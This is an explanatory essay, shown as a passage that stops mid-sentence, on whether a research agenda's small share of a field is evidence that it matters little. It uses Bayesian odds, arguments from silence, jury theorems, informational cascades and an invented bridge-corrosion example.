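# Can a research agenda's small share of a field count as evidence that it matters little?

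## The argument and the terms it uses

In the argument from small share, someone concludes that a research agenda matters little because few people work on it, or because it has few papers or little money. A research agenda is a connected set of questions and methods that a group of researchers pursues within a larger field. The argument appeals to students, funders and scientists from other specialties because counting researchers is much easier than gaining an expert's understanding. Physicists have reasoned this way about string theory and its rivals. Critics used the argument against early work on AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend.

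Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agenda has a small share of its field.
2. If the agenda mattered a great deal, competent researchers in the field would have noticed.
3. Having noticed, they would work on it, and its share would be larger.
4. So the agenda probably matters little.

The conclusion has to include "probably" because premises 2 and 3 are generalisations with exceptions. A small share can at most make it more likely that the agenda matters little. How much more likely depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such a share if the agenda matters little, divided by its probability if the agenda matters a lot.

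The physicist Sean Carroll relied on premises of this kind when two popular books attacked string theory, an attempt to describe gravity and the other forces in one framework. In *The String Theory Backlash* (2006), a post on his blog Preposterous Universe, he wrote that string theory dominated theoretical high-energy physics because it was the most promising route in "the considered judgment of a large number of smart people". He argued that supporters of smaller rivals should produce a surprising result instead of complaining, and that nobody can ask a department to hire in an area it does not think promising. Carroll granted that fads sway academic fields, but he still called experts' judgements the best guide available, if not always a correct one.

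A comparison with financial markets helps explain why someone might believe premises 2 and 3. In an efficient market, people spot profitable opportunities quickly, so an outsider rarely finds one that everyone else has missed. GiveWell's *Broad market efficiency* (2013) applied this idea to philanthropy. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, reasoned that people get non-financial rewards for doing good, such as recognition or pride in their work, and foundation staff had often told it that neglected areas attracted them. If there are enough such people, someone will tend to find and fund the best ignored ideas, even if nobody surveys the whole field. GiveWell treated this efficiency as a matter of degree and thought philanthropy was far from perfectly efficient. Replacing donors with researchers and causes with agendas gives roughly premises 2 and 3.

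A parallel version starts from poor results:

1. The agenda has produced few results so far, or weak ones.
2. If the field's goals depended on the agenda's questions, work on them would by now have produced something that the rest of the field could use.
3. So the agenda probably matters little.

The two versions easily run together, since weak results can keep researchers away and a shortage of researchers can keep results weak.

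In an invented case, a field of 2,000 researchers studies the safety of old concrete bridges. Inspectors look for damage with ultrasound, and nearly everyone in the field relies on their records. Twenty researchers, 1% of the field, ask whether ultrasound misses a slow kind of corrosion deep inside the concrete. After ten years they have some suggestive laboratory samples but no method that works on a standing bridge. An engineer who hears of this hidden-corrosion agenda for the first time might reason that the other 1,980 researchers understand bridges well and that many would have switched to the problem if it were serious, so it probably isn't.

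### Field, share and strategic importance

A field is a community of researchers who share larger goals, such as keeping bridges standing. An agenda's share is the fraction of the field's researchers, papers or money devoted to it, and these three fractions can differ. Corrosion researchers might write 30 of the field's 6,000 papers in a year, or 0.5%, but spend 3% of its money because drilling samples out of bridges is expensive.

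The choice of field makes a larger difference to the share. The same twenty people make up 0.05% of 40,000 researchers in civil engineering, but 20% of 100 researchers who study corrosion in bridges.

Real classifications leave the same freedom. OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, has four levels, which its *Subfields* lists as 4 domains, 26 fields, 252 subfields and 4,516 topics. OpenAlex explains that users can classify a paper at whichever level suits their question. The average field has about 174 topics, which each get roughly 0.6% of its papers on average, so an agenda with 1% would be larger than the average topic. The average subfield has only about 18 topics, which each get nearly 6% of its papers on average, so an agenda with 1% would be much smaller than the average topic.

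Physicists ran into this problem in 2016, after Sabine Hossenfelder called string theory overpopulated. The physicist who writes the blog 4 gravitons asked her what it was overpopulated with respect to. Nobody seemed to collect figures on how many people work in each subfield, so the blog's *Most of String Theory Is Not String Pheno* (2016) sorted the talks at the 2015 Strings conference by topic, which took some judgement calls. About two thirds dealt with quantum field theory or with methods of calculation useful to it, and the field-theory work does not depend on whether string theory is true. Only a small share were on string phenomenology, the attempt to connect the theory with experiment. The string phenomenologists' own conference drew 130 participants that year, against 190 at the conference for loop quantum gravity, string theory's best-known rival.

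A count of jobs had produced a very different result. In the comments on Preposterous Universe in 2006, the string theorist Jacques Distler agreed that a sample of nine high-energy theory groups employed no quantum gravity theorists outside string theory. String theory's rivals therefore had a share of zero in that count, even though the best known of them outnumbered the part of string theory closest to it in ambition in the other count.

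Strategic importance is how much the field's larger goals depend on answering the agenda's questions. For hidden corrosion, that means how many bridges the field would wrongly pass as safe if those questions were never answered. The physicist Alvin Weinberg made a related distinction in *Criteria for scientific choice* (1964), where he asked how a society should choose among sciences that compete for its money, such as oceanography and high-energy physics. According to Physics Today's *What criteria should be used to establish funding priorities*, his internal criteria concern whether a field is ready for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent, while his external criteria concern what the work contributes to technology, society and neighbouring sciences. Strategic importance is an external criterion in this sense, applied to one agenda within a field.

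The mathematician Richard Hamming used "important" differently. In his lecture *You And Your Research* (Hamming, 1986), he counted a problem as important only if there was a reasonable way to attack it. Time travel, teleportation and antigravity were not important problems, he said in a passage quoted in *The Hamming Question*, because nobody had a way to attack them, however large the reward for success. By his definition, a problem that nobody knows how to make progress on is unimportant. The claim that it also lacks strategic importance needs separate support, since a great deal could depend on a question that nobody can yet approach.

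### Dung beetles and human extinction

The best-known comparison of research shares is a bar chart in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). It shows the number of academic papers on human extinction alongside the numbers on dung beetles, snowboarding and zinc oxalate, all from the Scopus database in August 2012. Bostrom found it striking how little attention extinction got compared with less important topics. He adds in a footnote that much academic literature bears on particular risks to humanity without addressing extinction as such.

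A later blog post, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, tested the comparison with Google Scholar on 4 February 2019, counting results since 2018. It found more results for dung beetles, by a margin that depended on the search terms.

| Search terms | Results since 2018 | Per 100 dung beetle results |
|---|---|---|
| "Dung beetle" or "dung beetles" | 1,830 | 100 |
| "Human extinction" | 449 | 25 |
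| The same, or "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" | 940 | 51 |
| The same, plus terms for asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and gamma ray bursts | 1,180 | 64 |

Other adjustments changed which topic had more results. When the author excluded bare citations from the Google Scholar results, the dung beetle count fell from 1,830 to 1,080 while the count for the longest extinction search hardly changed, which put extinction ahead. Adding "mass extinction" to the search terms raised the extinction count to more than double the dung beetle count, but nearly all the papers with that phrase were about natural history. When the author read a sample from the longest extinction search, many of the papers had nothing to do with risks to humanity, whereas the dung beetle papers were all about dung beetles. With the irrelevant papers removed, dung beetles again had more results.

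The author thought the counts probably show that more people earn a living from biology involving dung beetles than from the study of human extinction, and that they can publish more easily. The counts cannot show how much work or money goes to each topic in total, because governments and others outside academia probably spend far more on human extinction than on beetles. They also cannot show how successful the average researcher on either topic is. The exercise made it clearer to the author that beetle research is easier to start. A student can take some traps to a national park and begin collecting beetles, while there are few classes on extinction risk and few lists of its open questions.

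A reader commenting on *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* objected to the comparison with dung beetles. Extinction risk is more or less an entire field, the reader argued, so the proper comparison might be with all papers on animals, or all of biology. That would make extinction's share look much smaller.

More careful counting does not remove the difficulty. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched OpenAlex for every document containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437. After they removed clusters of papers on unrelated matters, such as the risk an illness poses to a patient, a little over 150 documents remained for 2023, up from about 10 for 2010. The 2019 Google Scholar search, which also included "human extinction", had returned 940 results for about thirteen months, when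 the literature was younger. Jehn and colleagues also warn that much more research is relevant to these risks than uses the terms.

Funding can be undercounted in the same way. In 2012 GiveWell thought meta-research, the study of how research works, was a promising area that no major foundation supported. When it looked more closely, it found several major funders with a specific interest in the area. It also found that funders focused on other fields often paid for meta-research within those fields, where a search for "meta-research" would miss it.

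### Neighbouring claims, and the opposite inference

The claim that an agenda matters little is easily confused with the claim that the idea behind it is false. An agenda consists of questions and methods, and a question can matter whatever its answer. If ultrasound turns out to catch all the corrosion, the twenty researchers' suspicion was wrong, but the field may still have badly needed to know. Scientific American's *Science Is Not about Getting More “Likes”* is about truth rather than importance. It criticizes theoretical physicists for treating ideas such as string theory and the multiverse as self-evident without experimental evidence, and for measuring success by popularity among peers. Someone could accept this criticism and still think quantum gravity is an important subject.

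Difficulty is also separate from importance. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that the careers charity measures how solvable a problem is by the percentage of it that a doubling of resources would solve. Doubling might remove 10% or more of the damage from an easy problem, and perhaps 1% from a hard one. A hard problem can still be the one on which everything else depends. *Neglectedness is not enough* considers problems on which progress would bring prompt rewards in economics, political science and international relations, and infers from their neglect that they are intractable. The argument from small share also starts from neglect but concludes that a problem is unimportant, whereas the essay assumes that its problems are important.

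Whether a particular person should join an agenda is yet another question. Koehler (2021), in *Investigate a potentially pressing but unexplored global issue*, describes work on unexplored problems as potentially very high in impact and also very difficult to succeed at. Much depends on the person, and *Against neglectedness* criticises 80,000 Hours for giving individual traits too little weight. Distler remarked in the 2006 exchange that the motives for hiring string theorists differ from the motives for doing string theory, since a department also wants colleagues who can help people in adjoining specialties. A student might therefore be right to avoid the hidden-corrosion agenda because there are too few jobs or because they lack the patience, without having any view on how much it matters.

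Some people take the same small share as a reason to join. They appeal to neglectedness, which EA Forum's *Neglectedness* defines by the amount of resources a problem currently receives, and reason that one more researcher adds more where there are few. They already believe the problem matters and are judging how much another researcher would add. The argument from small share is about whether the problem matters at all, and it relies on trust in how researchers choose their work.

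Both inferences need an accurate count of the work being done. Narrowing the question makes neglect easy to find. A reply to Prometheus in *Prometheus's Shortform* observes that AI safety has become more mainstream, but that many very important topics within it have fewer than five people seriously working on them. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* says that low estimates of the effort on AI safety helped persuade its author that nothing was more worth working on. One such estimate was Bostrom's 2016 remark that any of the big company buildings along a highway had more resources than humanity was spending on the problem. The author later judged these estimates too low because they came from the effective altruism movement, a community looking for the most effective ways to do good, and left out research done outside it.

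## When the silence of a field is evidence

A historian who argues from silence infers that an event never happened because a source that ought to mention it does not. The argument from small share works the same way, with a field's researchers in place of the source.

Philosophers have often dismissed a close relative of this reasoning, the argument from ignorance, as a fallacy. In such an argument, someone concludes that a claim is false because nobody has evidence for it. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, defend some versions as legitimate and describe the textbook examples as weak rather than unsound. Cummings (2020), in *Arguing from Ignorance*, gives two examples she regards as sound. In one, a timetable for the Belfast to Dublin train lists stops at Dundalk and Drogheda, so the train does not stop at Newry. In the other, a trial of a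 cholesterol drug on 10,000 people in five countries produced no evidence of harm, and independent experts reviewed the results, so the drug does not cause harm.

According to Cummings, an argument like this needs a body of knowledge that contains everything relevant, and an extensive search through it. A railway timetable easily meets both conditions. A list of what 2,000 bridge researchers are working on is less complete, because nobody compiles such a list to cover every important question.

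### How far a small share should move a belief

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which an observation should change someone's confidence. It is easiest to use with odds. A person who gives an agenda a 10% chance of being important thinks it nine times as likely to be unimportant, so the odds of unimportance are 9 to 1. On learning that the agenda has a small share, the person multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio:

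new odds = old odds × P(small share | unimportant) ÷ P(small share | important)

Here P means probability and the vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose that 10% of agendas are important, and that 60% of important agendas and 95% of unimportant ones have only about 1% of their field's researchers. An unimportant agenda is then about 1.6 times as likely to be this small as an important one. Among 1,000 agendas, 60 of the 100 important ones and 855 of the 900 unimportant ones would be small. Of those 915 small agendas, 60 would be important, so learning that an agenda is small lowers the chance that it is important from 10% to about 6.6%.

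The percentages are only illustrative, but changing them shows what the conclusion depends on.

| Important agendas that stay small | Unimportant agendas that stay small | Likelihood ratio | Chance of importance, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 1.6 | 6.6% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5 | 1.2% |
| 95% | 95% | 1 | 10% |

The strength of this evidence depends mostly on how often important agendas stay small. If half of them do, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 2, because at most 100% of unimportant agendas can be small. An argument from small share can therefore be strong only if important agendas rarely stay small, which premises 2 and 3 are meant to establish.

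If important and unimportant research agendas stay small equally often, an agenda's small share of a field is no evidence that it matters little. The same reasoning applies to Bertrand Russell's imagined china teapot, which orbits the Sun and is too small to detect from Earth. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) point out in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* that astronomers would lack evidence of the teapot whether or not it existed, so the lack of evidence should not change anyone's mind.

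The starting probability matters too. Someone who began with a 50% chance that the agenda was important would end at 39% with a ratio of 1.6, and at 9.5% with a ratio of 9.5. So two people who agree on how much evidence a small share provides can still disagree about whether the agenda deserves attention.

Anyone who treats a large share as a sign of importance has to treat a small share as some sign of unimportance. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, calls this the "risk principle": an experiment that could confirm a hypothesis must also be able to disconfirm it. The slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence therefore cannot be literally true. But a small share can be much weaker evidence than a large one if most agendas are small whether or not they matter. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 agendas are important, and that 60% of the important ones and 95% of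 the unimportant ones are small. Then 40 important and 45 unimportant agendas are large. Learning that an agenda is large raises its chance of being important from 10% to 47%, while learning that it is small lowers the chance by only 3.4 percentage points.

Strevens also doubts how much scientists can do with evidence from absence. He imagines an expedition that digs for fossils of a form intermediate between two species and finds none. If the form never existed, the expedition was bound to find nothing. If it did exist, the chance of finding nothing depends on how the animals lived, how often their remains fossilised and whether any fossils lay where the expedition dug. Scientists may estimate these differently, so they can agree that the failure counts against the form's existence but disagree about whether it counts a lot or hardly at all. People can disagree in the same way about how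 often important agendas stay small, and that estimate accounts for the whole difference between 6.6% and 1.2%.

### Whether anyone would have noticed

The philosopher Timothy McGrew found a way to make such estimates less of a guess. Milstead (2018), in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, explains it through a Victorian dispute. The critic Walter Richard Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the church historian Eusebius never mentions that he did. McGrew would have a historian ask three things about a silent author:

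1. If the event happened, how likely was the author to notice it?
2. If he noticed it, how likely was he to record it?
3. If he recorded it, how likely was the record to survive and reach historians today?

The historian multiplies the three answers to estimate how likely the evidence would be if the event had happened. The product can be low even when each answer is fairly high. If each is 90%, the product is 73%, and silence raises the historian's belief that the event did not happen from 50% to 79%. If each is 67%, the product is 30%, and silence raises that belief from 50% to less than 60%.

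Cassels's argument needed six steps instead of three, because Papias had to notice the fact, record it and have his record survive, and then Eusebius had to do the same. If each step had a 95% chance, the silence would raise a 50% belief in Cassels's conclusion to 79%. If each had a 60% chance, it would rise only to about 51%.

An argument from silence requires an estimate of how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and McGrew considers this the most problematic step. He attributes the argument's appeal to a known cognitive bias that affects the estimate. Writers often express the estimate as a feeling of certainty. Milstead quotes the New Testament scholar Bart Ehrman, who writes that if whoever wrote Mark's Gospel had believed in the virgin birth, "surely" he would have mentioned it.

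For an important research agenda to show a large share, researchers must notice the question's importance, start work on it, and have their work appear in the outsider's count. The first two steps are premises 2 and 3. The count can fail even when both hold, as it did with funding for meta-research. If an agenda starts with a 10% chance of being important, and 95% of unimportant agendas stay small, the effect of seeing a small share depends on how reliable the steps are. If each step has a 90% chance of happening for an important agenda, a small share lowers the chance of importance to 3%. If each has a two-thirds chance, the chance of importance falls only to 7.6%.

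The noticing step is weak for the hidden-corrosion agenda. If ultrasound misses the corrosion, the records that nearly everyone relies on look as clean as they would if there were none. Until bridges begin to fail, most of the other 1,980 researchers would see the same thing in either case, much like the astronomers with the teapot.

Most people infer less from someone's silence when that person is in no position to know the answer. Young and colleagues had 325 people in Britain read dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about whether the government's tax reforms had worked. When a finance minister dodged a question about success, readers thought the reforms had failed, presumably because a minister with good news would have shared it. They drew a weaker conclusion when the politician was a junior member of parliament with no role in finance, who might not have known.

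The readers also considered what the politician would have liked to say, and researchers' incentives matter in a similar way. If proof of serious corrosion would bring grants and recognition, the lack of people looking for it is stronger evidence. It is weaker evidence if such proof would discredit the records on which most researchers have built their careers, because they had a reason not to look.

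### "If that were true I would have heard about it by now"

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg studied the same inference from the perspective of the person who hears nothing, in works including *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). He calls a belief coverage-supported when it rests on the thought in that title. In a newspaper article, *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* (2022), he describes a friend who confidently denied that extreme world poverty had fallen over the previous two decades, reasoning that he would have heard. Poverty had fallen a great deal, but the decline had received relatively little news coverage.

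Goldberg sets five conditions for this kind of inference to be reliable. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* illustrates them with a woman in Manhattan whose inference meets all five. She overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States and rejects the rumour because no newspaper has reported it. An engineer who dismisses the possibility of hidden corrosion because nobody has reported any has much weaker grounds.

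| Condition | Has Canada declared war? | Is hidden corrosion serious? |
|---|---|---|
| Source existence: someone reports on such matters | National newspapers do | Bridge researchers do, but only twenty study deep corrosion |
| Reliable coverage: they find and publish such facts | A war is hard to miss | Doubtful while nearly everyone relies on ultrasound |
| Sufficient interval: they have had enough time | An hour or so is enough | A slow process may take decades to show |
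| Silence: no report has arrived | None has | None, apart from some suggestive laboratory samples |
| Receptivity: a report would reach this person | Yes, if her internet connection works | Not reliably, if the engineer has only just heard of the agenda |

Evidence must also spread beyond the source that first picks it up, a point on which Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, agree with the philosopher Axel Gelfert. A global news agency, for instance, relies on reporters in the field, and national agencies rely on the global one. In research, twenty specialists might find something alarming and publish it in a journal that nobody else in their field reads. The other researchers would then carry on as before, and their inaction would not be evidence about the finding.

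A person may have no sign that their coverage is bad. In another example from *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, a white factory worker in Detroit in the 1980s hears from a colleague that police constantly stop black drivers for no legitimate reason. He dismisses this because he thinks the *Detroit Free Press* would have reported it. The colleague is right, but racial injustice has kept the news from reaching the worker. He reasons the same way as the woman in Manhattan, and he may feel just as sure.

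Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, extends the idea of coverage from newspapers to experts. Hrishikesh Joshi had argued that laypeople are entitled to trust experts only if experts respond even to bad objections. Levy replied that people who cannot judge an objection cannot judge the response either. They can instead reason that experts would have addressed the objection by now if it were good. To reason this way, they need good grounds to believe that experts would address an objection worth addressing and change their minds if it were strong enough, and that news of the change would get out.

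Levy thinks news of a change spreads only when the subject is prominent. He would not dismiss a video that put the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 2.45 to 3.98 degrees instead of 2.5 to 4, because the media would probably ignore such a small revision. He also would not dismiss one that gave a new date for the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini. Media coverage supports a layperson's trust in the broad outlines of the science behind public policy, but the importance of one agenda within a field is usually a more specialised matter.

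An outsider can look up an agenda's share of a field without waiting for newspapers to cover it, but still relies on researchers having considered whether the agenda matters and acted on their conclusions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, faced this difficulty when he tried to judge early AI alignment research partly by which experts were absent from it.

### Having no argument either way

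Someone who doubts an agenda may argue that few people work on it and that nobody has given a good reason to think it matters. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, worked out when a lack of good arguments for a claim is evidence against it.

They built on the no-alternatives argument, which Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger had analysed in 2015. In that argument, a theory meets several desirable conditions, scientists have tried hard to find another theory that also meets them, and their failure counts in the theory's favour. Physicists use it for theories that they cannot yet test. A long, unsuccessful search suggests that few rival theories exist, and the fewer there are, the more probable the theory is. The failure can therefore support a theory about particles, even though such a theory predicts nothing about whether physicists will think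 of a rival.

Eva and Hartmann replaced the rival theories with good arguments for a claim. Their four conditions, put in words, are:

1. The person is not certain how many good arguments for the claim exist.
2. The more good arguments exist, the more probable the claim is.
3. The more good arguments exist, the less likely the person is to have found none.
4. Once the person knows how many exist, having found none says nothing further about the claim.

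Given these conditions, they prove that finding no good argument lowers the claim's probability, provided that at least two possible numbers of arguments give different probabilities in both condition 2 and condition 3. The theorem does not give the size of the decrease.

Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that there are three good arguments for the importance of hidden corrosion and that there are none. The chance that hidden corrosion is important would be 15% with three arguments and 5% with none, which averages to 10%. The engineer searches for arguments and finds nothing. This result was certain if no good arguments exist and had a 40% chance if there are three, so the chance of importance falls to 7.9%. If the engineer never searches, finding nothing is certain in both cases, and the chance stays at 10%.

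Eva and Hartmann themselves raise what they call the most pressing criticism, which is that the same reasoning also works against the opposite claim. A person who has found no good argument for God's existence may also have found none for God's non-existence, and by the theorem each absence is evidence against the claim that lacks an argument. Anyone who considers only one absence leaves out relevant evidence.

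They answer that people sometimes need to consider only the arguments in favour. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson held that this is true of claims that something exists. He argued that nobody needs a separate proof that there are no green goblins, because such a proof would consist only of the lack of any good reason to believe in them. Eva and Hartmann accept that the theorem can apply in special cases like this, but call Hanson's position on God controversial.

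The criticism is serious for an agenda that few people have considered. The bridge researchers have published no convincing case that hidden corrosion matters, and none that ultrasound catches it. These two absences at least partly cancel out. A starting estimate of 10% already reflects the view that most agendas matter little, so also placing the burden of proof on the agenda's supporters would count that view twice.

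### When something else explains the share

Condition 4 in Eva and Hartmann's list is an example of what philosophers call screening off. Once a person knows how many good arguments exist, the failure to find any adds nothing. The cause of a small share can have the same effect. For someone who knows that cause, the share says nothing more about importance if

P(small share | important, cause) = P(small share | unimportant, cause)

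Suppose that bridge owners let only twenty researchers drill into standing bridges, because of traffic and insurance. The hidden-corrosion agenda then cannot grow beyond twenty people, however important it is. The probability of a small share is 100% whether or not the agenda is important, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An engineer who had lowered the probability that it is important from 10% to 6.6%, or to 1.2%, because of its small share should return to 10% on learning about the limit.

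A cause can explain away a shortage of research only if it has nothing to do with the topic's importance. If bridge owners restrict drilling because their engineers cut into old bridges and found sound concrete, the restriction is itself a sign that hidden corrosion is rare. The cause must also account for the whole shortage. If the owners would admit two hundred researchers and only twenty have applied, the limit does not explain why so few applied.

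Even a suspicion that an obstacle unrelated to importance kept an agenda small can greatly weaken the evidence from its small share. Suppose important agendas stay small only 10% of the time when nothing holds them back, so that a small share lowers the chance of importance to 1.2%. If there is an even chance that such an obstacle would have kept the agenda small anyway, the same share lowers the chance of importance only to 5.9%. These obstacles are common. For instance, students find it harder to start research on human extinction than on dung beetles.

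Supporters of a small agenda can nearly always think of some obstacle that keeps researchers out, so they need evidence that the obstacle exists. Geologists have a similar dispute over when plate tectonics began. Some infer a late start because certain rocks, which they think form only when one plate slides beneath another, are missing from older parts of the record. Others reply that the rocks did form and erosion later destroyed them. Brewer (2024), in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, defends treating the rocks' absence as evidence even though geologists could not have strongly expected to find them. One of his reasons is that doing so leads geologists to test their assumptions about what erosion destroys. A small share can likewise give someone a reason to check whether the supposed obstacle keeps researchers out.

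### Unexamined, or examined and dropped

In his fossil example, Strevens assumes that the expedition completed its dig. If it had not returned yet, or its truck had broken down on the way, the lack of fossils would not be evidence either way about whether the intermediate form existed.

An agenda's share of a field can be small because researchers never examined it, or because they tested its main ideas and moved on, as most physicists did with cold fusion. The share may be 1% in either case, so we can't tell from the share alone which happened.

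To see how much an agenda's history matters, imagine 1,000 agendas, of which 100 are important. Important agendas more often show early promise, so researchers seriously examine 30 of the 100 important ones and 90 of the 900 unimportant ones. They then drop 3 of the 30 important agendas and 72 of the 90 unimportant ones. The agendas they keep grow large, and all the others are small.

| History | Important agendas | Unimportant agendas | Proportion important |
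|---|---|---|---|
| Never examined | 70 | 810 | 8% |
| Examined and dropped | 3 | 72 | 4% |
| Examined and kept | 27 | 18 | 60% |

An agenda that researchers once took seriously is more likely to be important, since 30 of the 120 agendas they examine are important, which is 25% instead of the original 10%. Their decision to drop it outweighs this. They drop unimportant agendas eight times as often as important ones, so being dropped has a likelihood ratio of 8 against importance and lowers the chance from 25% to 4%. Never having been examined is much weaker evidence against importance, with a ratio of only about 1.3. An outsider who knows only that an agenda is small should put the chance that it is important at 7.6%, close to the figure for unexamined agendas, because most small agendas were never examined.

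The 4% figure depends on the assumption that researchers left because of what they found. If they left because a funder closed its bridge programme, their departure is no more informative than the limit on drilling. They may also have examined less than the outsider supposes. A team that gives up on one way of detecting deep corrosion has shown that the method fails, but may have learned nothing about how much corrosion there is.

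The engineer who dismissed hidden corrosion could therefore ask how many of the other 1,980 researchers have cut into a bridge that had passed an ultrasound inspection. If three hundred have done so and found sound concrete, their lack of interest in the agenda is good evidence that it matters little. If hardly any have, the researchers' lack of interest is very weak evidence, however many of them share it.

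## Whether a headcount adds up independent judgements

Someone may answer that 1,980 trained people are unlikely to all be wrong, even if few of them have cut into a bridge. This argument treats every researcher who works on something else as a vote against the hidden-corrosion agenda. The best support for this argument is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states two conditions for it. Each voter must be more likely than not to be right, with the same probability for all, and the voters must be independent, so that one voter being right doesn't change the probability that another is. If both conditions hold, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches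 100%.

Suppose each voter is independently right two times in three. In a group of three, the majority is right if all three are right (8/27) or exactly two are (12/27), for a total of 20/27, or 74%. The majority is right 88% of the time in a group of 11, and more than 99.9% of the time in a group of 101. A large group can be reliable even if each member is only slightly better than chance. If 1,980 researchers each independently had a 55% chance of judging hidden corrosion correctly, the chance of a wrong majority would be less than 1 in 100,000.

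An independent judgement that is right two times in three has a likelihood ratio of 2, so ten that agree multiply the odds in favour of their conclusion by 1,024. Someone who was 90% sure that hidden corrosion mattered would be less than 1% sure after ten such judgements against it. If the other 1,980 researchers had each judged the question independently, the argument from small share would be overwhelming.

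Voters who never influence one another can still share a source of error, so a secret ballot does not make their votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia's examples include shared evidence, such as a witness the whole jury hears, and shared concepts and methods. Bridge researchers likewise share the ultrasound records as evidence.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that these records are sound. Each researcher has a 70% chance of being right if the records are sound, and a 30% chance if they are misleading. A single researcher is then right 62% of the time, and a majority of three 67%. A majority of thousands is right 80% of the time, because it is almost certainly right when the records are sound and almost certainly wrong when they are misleading, and adding more researchers cannot raise that figure. For an outsider, the verdict of such a majority has a likelihood ratio of 4, the same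 as two agreeing, independent judgements that are each right two times in three.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe the independence condition as "notoriously violated" and prove a version of the theorem with weaker conditions. In their version, large groups are fallible but still judge better than small ones. A larger headcount is therefore some evidence, but a thousand people who rely on the same records may provide little more evidence than two or three who rely on separate records.

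### How a crowd can follow its first few members

Copying can weaken a headcount as evidence more than shared evidence does. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the example of a paper that two journals have rejected. A referee at a third journal who knows about the rejections has a reason to reject the paper too, whatever he thinks of it. Abhijit Banerjee independently developed a similar model of herd behaviour, published the same year.

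In the basic model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, in this case whether to join a research agenda. The agenda is equally likely to be worth joining or not. Each researcher has some private evidence, such as an impression from a talk, that points to the right choice two times in three. Each also sees what earlier researchers chose, but not the evidence behind those choices.

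1. The first researcher follows her own sign.
2. The second works out the first one's sign from her choice. If his own sign agrees, he does the same as she did. If it disagrees, the two signs cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If the first two chose differently, their choices cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. If both stayed away, the third stays away too, even with an encouraging sign.

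The third researcher's encouraging sign cancels the first one's discouraging sign, which leaves only the second one's choice. After seeing the first stay away, the second would also stay away with probability 5/6 if the agenda is not worth joining, and 2/3 if it is. That makes it 56% likely that the agenda is not worth joining, so the third reasonably stays away. The fourth knows that she would have stayed away whatever her sign was, so he learns nothing from her choice. He and everyone after him are in the same position as she was. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade.

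For an agenda that is worth joining, the first two researchers can produce three outcomes:

| Outcome | How it comes about | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both join | Two encouraging signs (4/9), or an encouraging one followed by a discouraging one and a coin toss for joining (1/9) | 5/9 |
| Both stay away | Two discouraging signs (1/9), or a discouraging one followed by an encouraging one and a coin toss against joining (1/9) | 2/9 |
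| One joins | The signs differ and the coin toss goes against the first researcher's choice | 2/9 |

If only one joins, the next two researchers start afresh with the same probabilities. Sooner or later a pair agrees and everyone follows. The chance that the crowd settles on staying away, which is the wrong choice, is therefore

2/9 ÷ (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7, or about 29%

The chance that no cascade has begun after ten researchers is less than 0.1%, and once one begins, adding more researchers does not make the crowd more reliable. One researcher alone would be wrong 33% of the time. A majority of three who judged separately would be wrong 26% of the time, which is better than thousands of researchers who watch each other would do. Even if private signs are right nine times in ten, the crowd ends up wrong 6% of the time.

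If an outsider sees 1,980 researchers stay away from the agenda in such a cascade, the likelihood ratio against it is 2.5 (5/7 divided by 2/7), compared with 2 for a single independent judgement.

The calculation does not show how often real fields go wrong, because real researchers do not each decide once, in a fixed order, and they can see more than each other's choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if people could see earlier signs as well as earlier choices, a long enough run of contrary signs would reverse the crowd's choice. Scientists publish their evidence, which protects them from cascades about the questions they write papers on. They rarely publish their reasons for passing over a topic, so the model fits their choice of topic better than it fits their answers to those questions.

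Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on so little information that a small piece of public news can reverse them. If a cascade is keeping researchers away from hidden corrosion, a striking result that they all hear about should bring some of them in. Supporters who have already published such a result and seen nobody respond need another explanation for why researchers stay away.

### When a second opinion adds weight

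In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman explains when agreement among experts should count as evidence for someone who cannot judge the subject. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru is reliable, so is each follower, but an outsider who already knows the guru's opinion gains no further evidence from theirs. Goldman says the same of rumours that people repeat without checking.

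Suppose an outsider knows that expert X believes a claim, and then hears that Y believes it too. Y's agreement adds support only if

P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is true) > P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is false)

The condition can fail even if Y only sometimes copies X. If Y adopts 80% of X's opinions, or 40%, his agreement adds nothing if he is just as likely to adopt the false ones as the true ones. It does add something if he used separate evidence, or if he went through X's reasons and would have noticed a mistake. Goldman thinks outsiders can often presume some independence among scientists, because scientists criticise one another. But he does not think outsiders can simply count heads when experts disagree, because the smaller group may be more reliable and more independent. For example, he would not tell a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered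 evolutionary scientists.

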